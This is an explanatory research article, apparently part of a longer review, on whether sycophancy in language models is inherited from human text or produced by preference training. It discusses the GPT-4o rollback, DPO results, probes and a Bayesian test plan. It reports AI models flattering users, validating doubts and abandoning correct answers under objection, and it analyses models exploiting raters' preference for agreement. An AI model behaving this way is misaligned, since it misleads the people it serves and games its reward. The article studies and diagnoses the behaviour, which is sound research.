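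Blank and colleagues also found a larger effect than the one in the table above, where DPO raised Olmo 3's rate of abandoning answers by only 3.3 points. The questions, objections and grading all differed. Yang and colleagues used stronger, escalating objections, and Olmo 3 already gave in to them 60.5% of the time before DPO, so the rate had less room to rise. For Tülu 3, all three research groups found that DPO slightly reduced the behaviour. The effect depends on the training recipe, so a verdict on one model doesn't apply to another.

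### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

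This is the best-known case in which sycophancy visibly increased after a developer changed the rewards, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and restoring the old version reversed all of these changes at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison in which only the thumbs signal differed. Users were also rating replies to their own prompts, which may reward agreement more than independent labelling does.

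An investigator can learn just as much from how the update passed its checks. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The other automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. The trial depended largely on whether users liked the replies, which was also part of the reward.

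### Did the model know the right answer?

Sycophancy tests often don't need a probe to rule out incapacity, because a model that answers correctly and then gives in to an objection has already produced the right answer. Sharma and colleagues used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, and the assistants still often repeated the user's wrong attribution.

Probes can help show how the switch happens. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that simple linear probes can detect and steer changes from a correct to an incorrect answer. The relevant parts of the model attended more to the words expressing the user's doubt. Gupta and colleagues subtracted a bias direction from the activations of five tuned models, which restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where a cue had led to a wrong one. Subtracting a random direction of the same size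 restored it in under 5%.

A high probe score still needs the usual controls, such as a comparison with text-only classifiers. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations to predict how strongly a reasoning model leaned towards the user's wrong answer, but for one model, text-only classifiers beat the probe by 8.7%.

The internals of earlier checkpoints give more evidence about the origin. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that directions for traits such as sycophancy formed within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining and could still be used to steer the finished model. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trace in their base models. Averaged over four model families, an explicit suggestion from the user added 0.17 to the AUC of a probe on the base model's activations, compared with 0.03 for five other kinds of misleading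 cue. Base models therefore represent something about a user's suggestion before any feedback training. But a model needs to represent flattery to predict a novel with a flatterer in it, so a direction for sycophancy isn't evidence that the model itself flatters anyone.

### The best case for each verdict

One reason to call sycophancy inherited is that base models already weigh claims by who makes them and agree with users' opinions more often than chance. Human conversation is full of deference and politeness, so a model could easily learn both from it. On every benchmark, the three models that Yang and colleagues followed were at least 92% as sycophantic after instruction tuning as they were after preference training. Instruction tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

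As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of the instruction data came from AI models that had themselves gone through preference training. The habit could therefore have begun as an exploiting error in those models. The evidence for inheritance would be stronger if a model trained only on older human text and human demonstrations showed the same habit, and if a comparison found that people give in to the same objections on the same questions.

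The case for exploitation rests on how models behave in conversation. In Yao and colleagues' test, base models largely kept their correct answers when they met an objection that gave no reason, while every tuned model gave in more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Human labellers favour answers that match the user's beliefs. Reward models trained on their labels score agreement above correction on a substantial minority of prompts, and selecting answers by those scores makes sycophancy more common on exactly those prompts. Raters without references more often choose answers that endorse a misconception when it is harder to spot. OpenAI itself said that a signal from users probably made the problem worse in GPT-4o.

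This case has a gap too. Yao and colleagues found that giving in was already common after instruction tuning, before any preference training, in the models they could test at that stage. Olmo 3 shows that a later rise can come from the choice of teachers. And raters who knowingly prefer a kind but false answer haven't been fooled.

On this evidence, the tendency to defer to a suggestion in the question seems to be inherited from humans and amplified by some training recipes. Giving in to an objection comes mostly from later training, but it's unclear how much of it is due to raters' blind spots.

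### Putting numbers on the evidence

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to combine test results. The rule multiplies each explanation's starting odds by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result if that explanation were true. Suppose a model answers correctly until the user objects, which makes incapacity unlikely, and the three remaining explanations start with equal odds. The investigator first finds that the error was present before feedback training, then that it grows under optimization pressure. All the likelihoods in this example are invented.

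| | Inherited | Amplified | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the error before feedback training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of growth under pressure | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Share of the total (1.06) | 15% | 68% | 17% |

Neither finding is enough alone. After the first, inheritance and amplification are tied at 44% each, and the second separates them. If the error had not grown, the second row would have been 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and inheritance would have reached 86%. Blank and colleagues found roughly this difference between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3.

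Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if, under each explanation, one result doesn't make the other more likely. Suppose the same AI judge is the gold evaluator in both tests and mistakes politeness for agreement. If training makes the model more polite, the judge's labels will show sycophancy at the start and growth afterwards, even if neither is real. If there is a 30% chance that the judge has this flaw, and the flaw guarantees both findings, the combined likelihood for inheritance becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.41. The same calculation gives 0.80 for amplification and 0.43 for exploitation, so the probability of amplification falls from 68% to 49%, while inheritance rises to about 25% and exploitation to about 26%.

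Human raters can share a flaw in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if working conditions push raters in the same direction, checking whether they agree won't expose the bias. In the GPT-4o episode, user approval influenced both the training and the trial, so the good trial result added little independent evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the list of explanations is complete. The list is incomplete for Olmo 3, because the habit came from the contrast between two teachers. If the investigator adds such a side effect as a fourth explanation, with equal starting odds and likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.9, amplification drops from 68% to 48% and the side effect gets 30%. The investigator then has to inspect the preference data, as Blank and colleagues did, to distinguish amplification from the side effect.

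### An order of work

The cheap tests come first, and each one determines whether the next is worth running.

| Step | Test | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask each question neutrally, then with a right and a wrong suggestion from the user | If the model fails the neutral question, treat that error as possible incapacity |
| 2 | Run the same prompts on the base and instruction-tuned models, and record the lead and push as well as the switches | A rate near zero in a base model that understands the task counts against inheritance; a jump at instruction tuning means checking who wrote the data |
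| 3 | Apply best-of-*n* with the training evaluator, separating prompts by whether it favours agreement | If the error shrinks here but grows in training, suspect a side effect |
| 4 | Give raters matched pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, with and without a reliable reference | If raters with the reference still choose agreement, they prefer it and haven't been fooled |
| 5 | Probe the model before and after training, if step 1 left doubt about what it knew | If the right answer has become harder to find, training may have damaged the model's knowledge |
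| 6 | Retrain from the starting policy with labels that are indifferent to agreement | If the rate stays up, the evaluator's preference for agreement isn't the cause; if it falls to its starting level, the error is an amplified bias; if it falls to zero, it is an exploiting error |

Step 6 takes the most resources and is the most decisive, so a developer may want to save it for errors that matter. An outsider with access only to the finished model can do only step 1 and part of step 4. These can show that the model is sycophantic and that raters tend to accept its sycophancy, but not where the sycophancy came from.

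The investigator should report "undetermined" when the earlier checkpoints are unavailable, when sound measurements of the same model disagree about growth, or when all the evidence depends on one unchecked judge. The same applies if the leading explanation depends on a guess. In the table of likelihoods, raising the chance of finding an exploiting error before feedback training from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts amplification to 54% and doubles exploitation to 34%. If a developer would choose a different remedy at those odds, the investigator should name the test that would settle the question and leave the verdict open until someone runs it.
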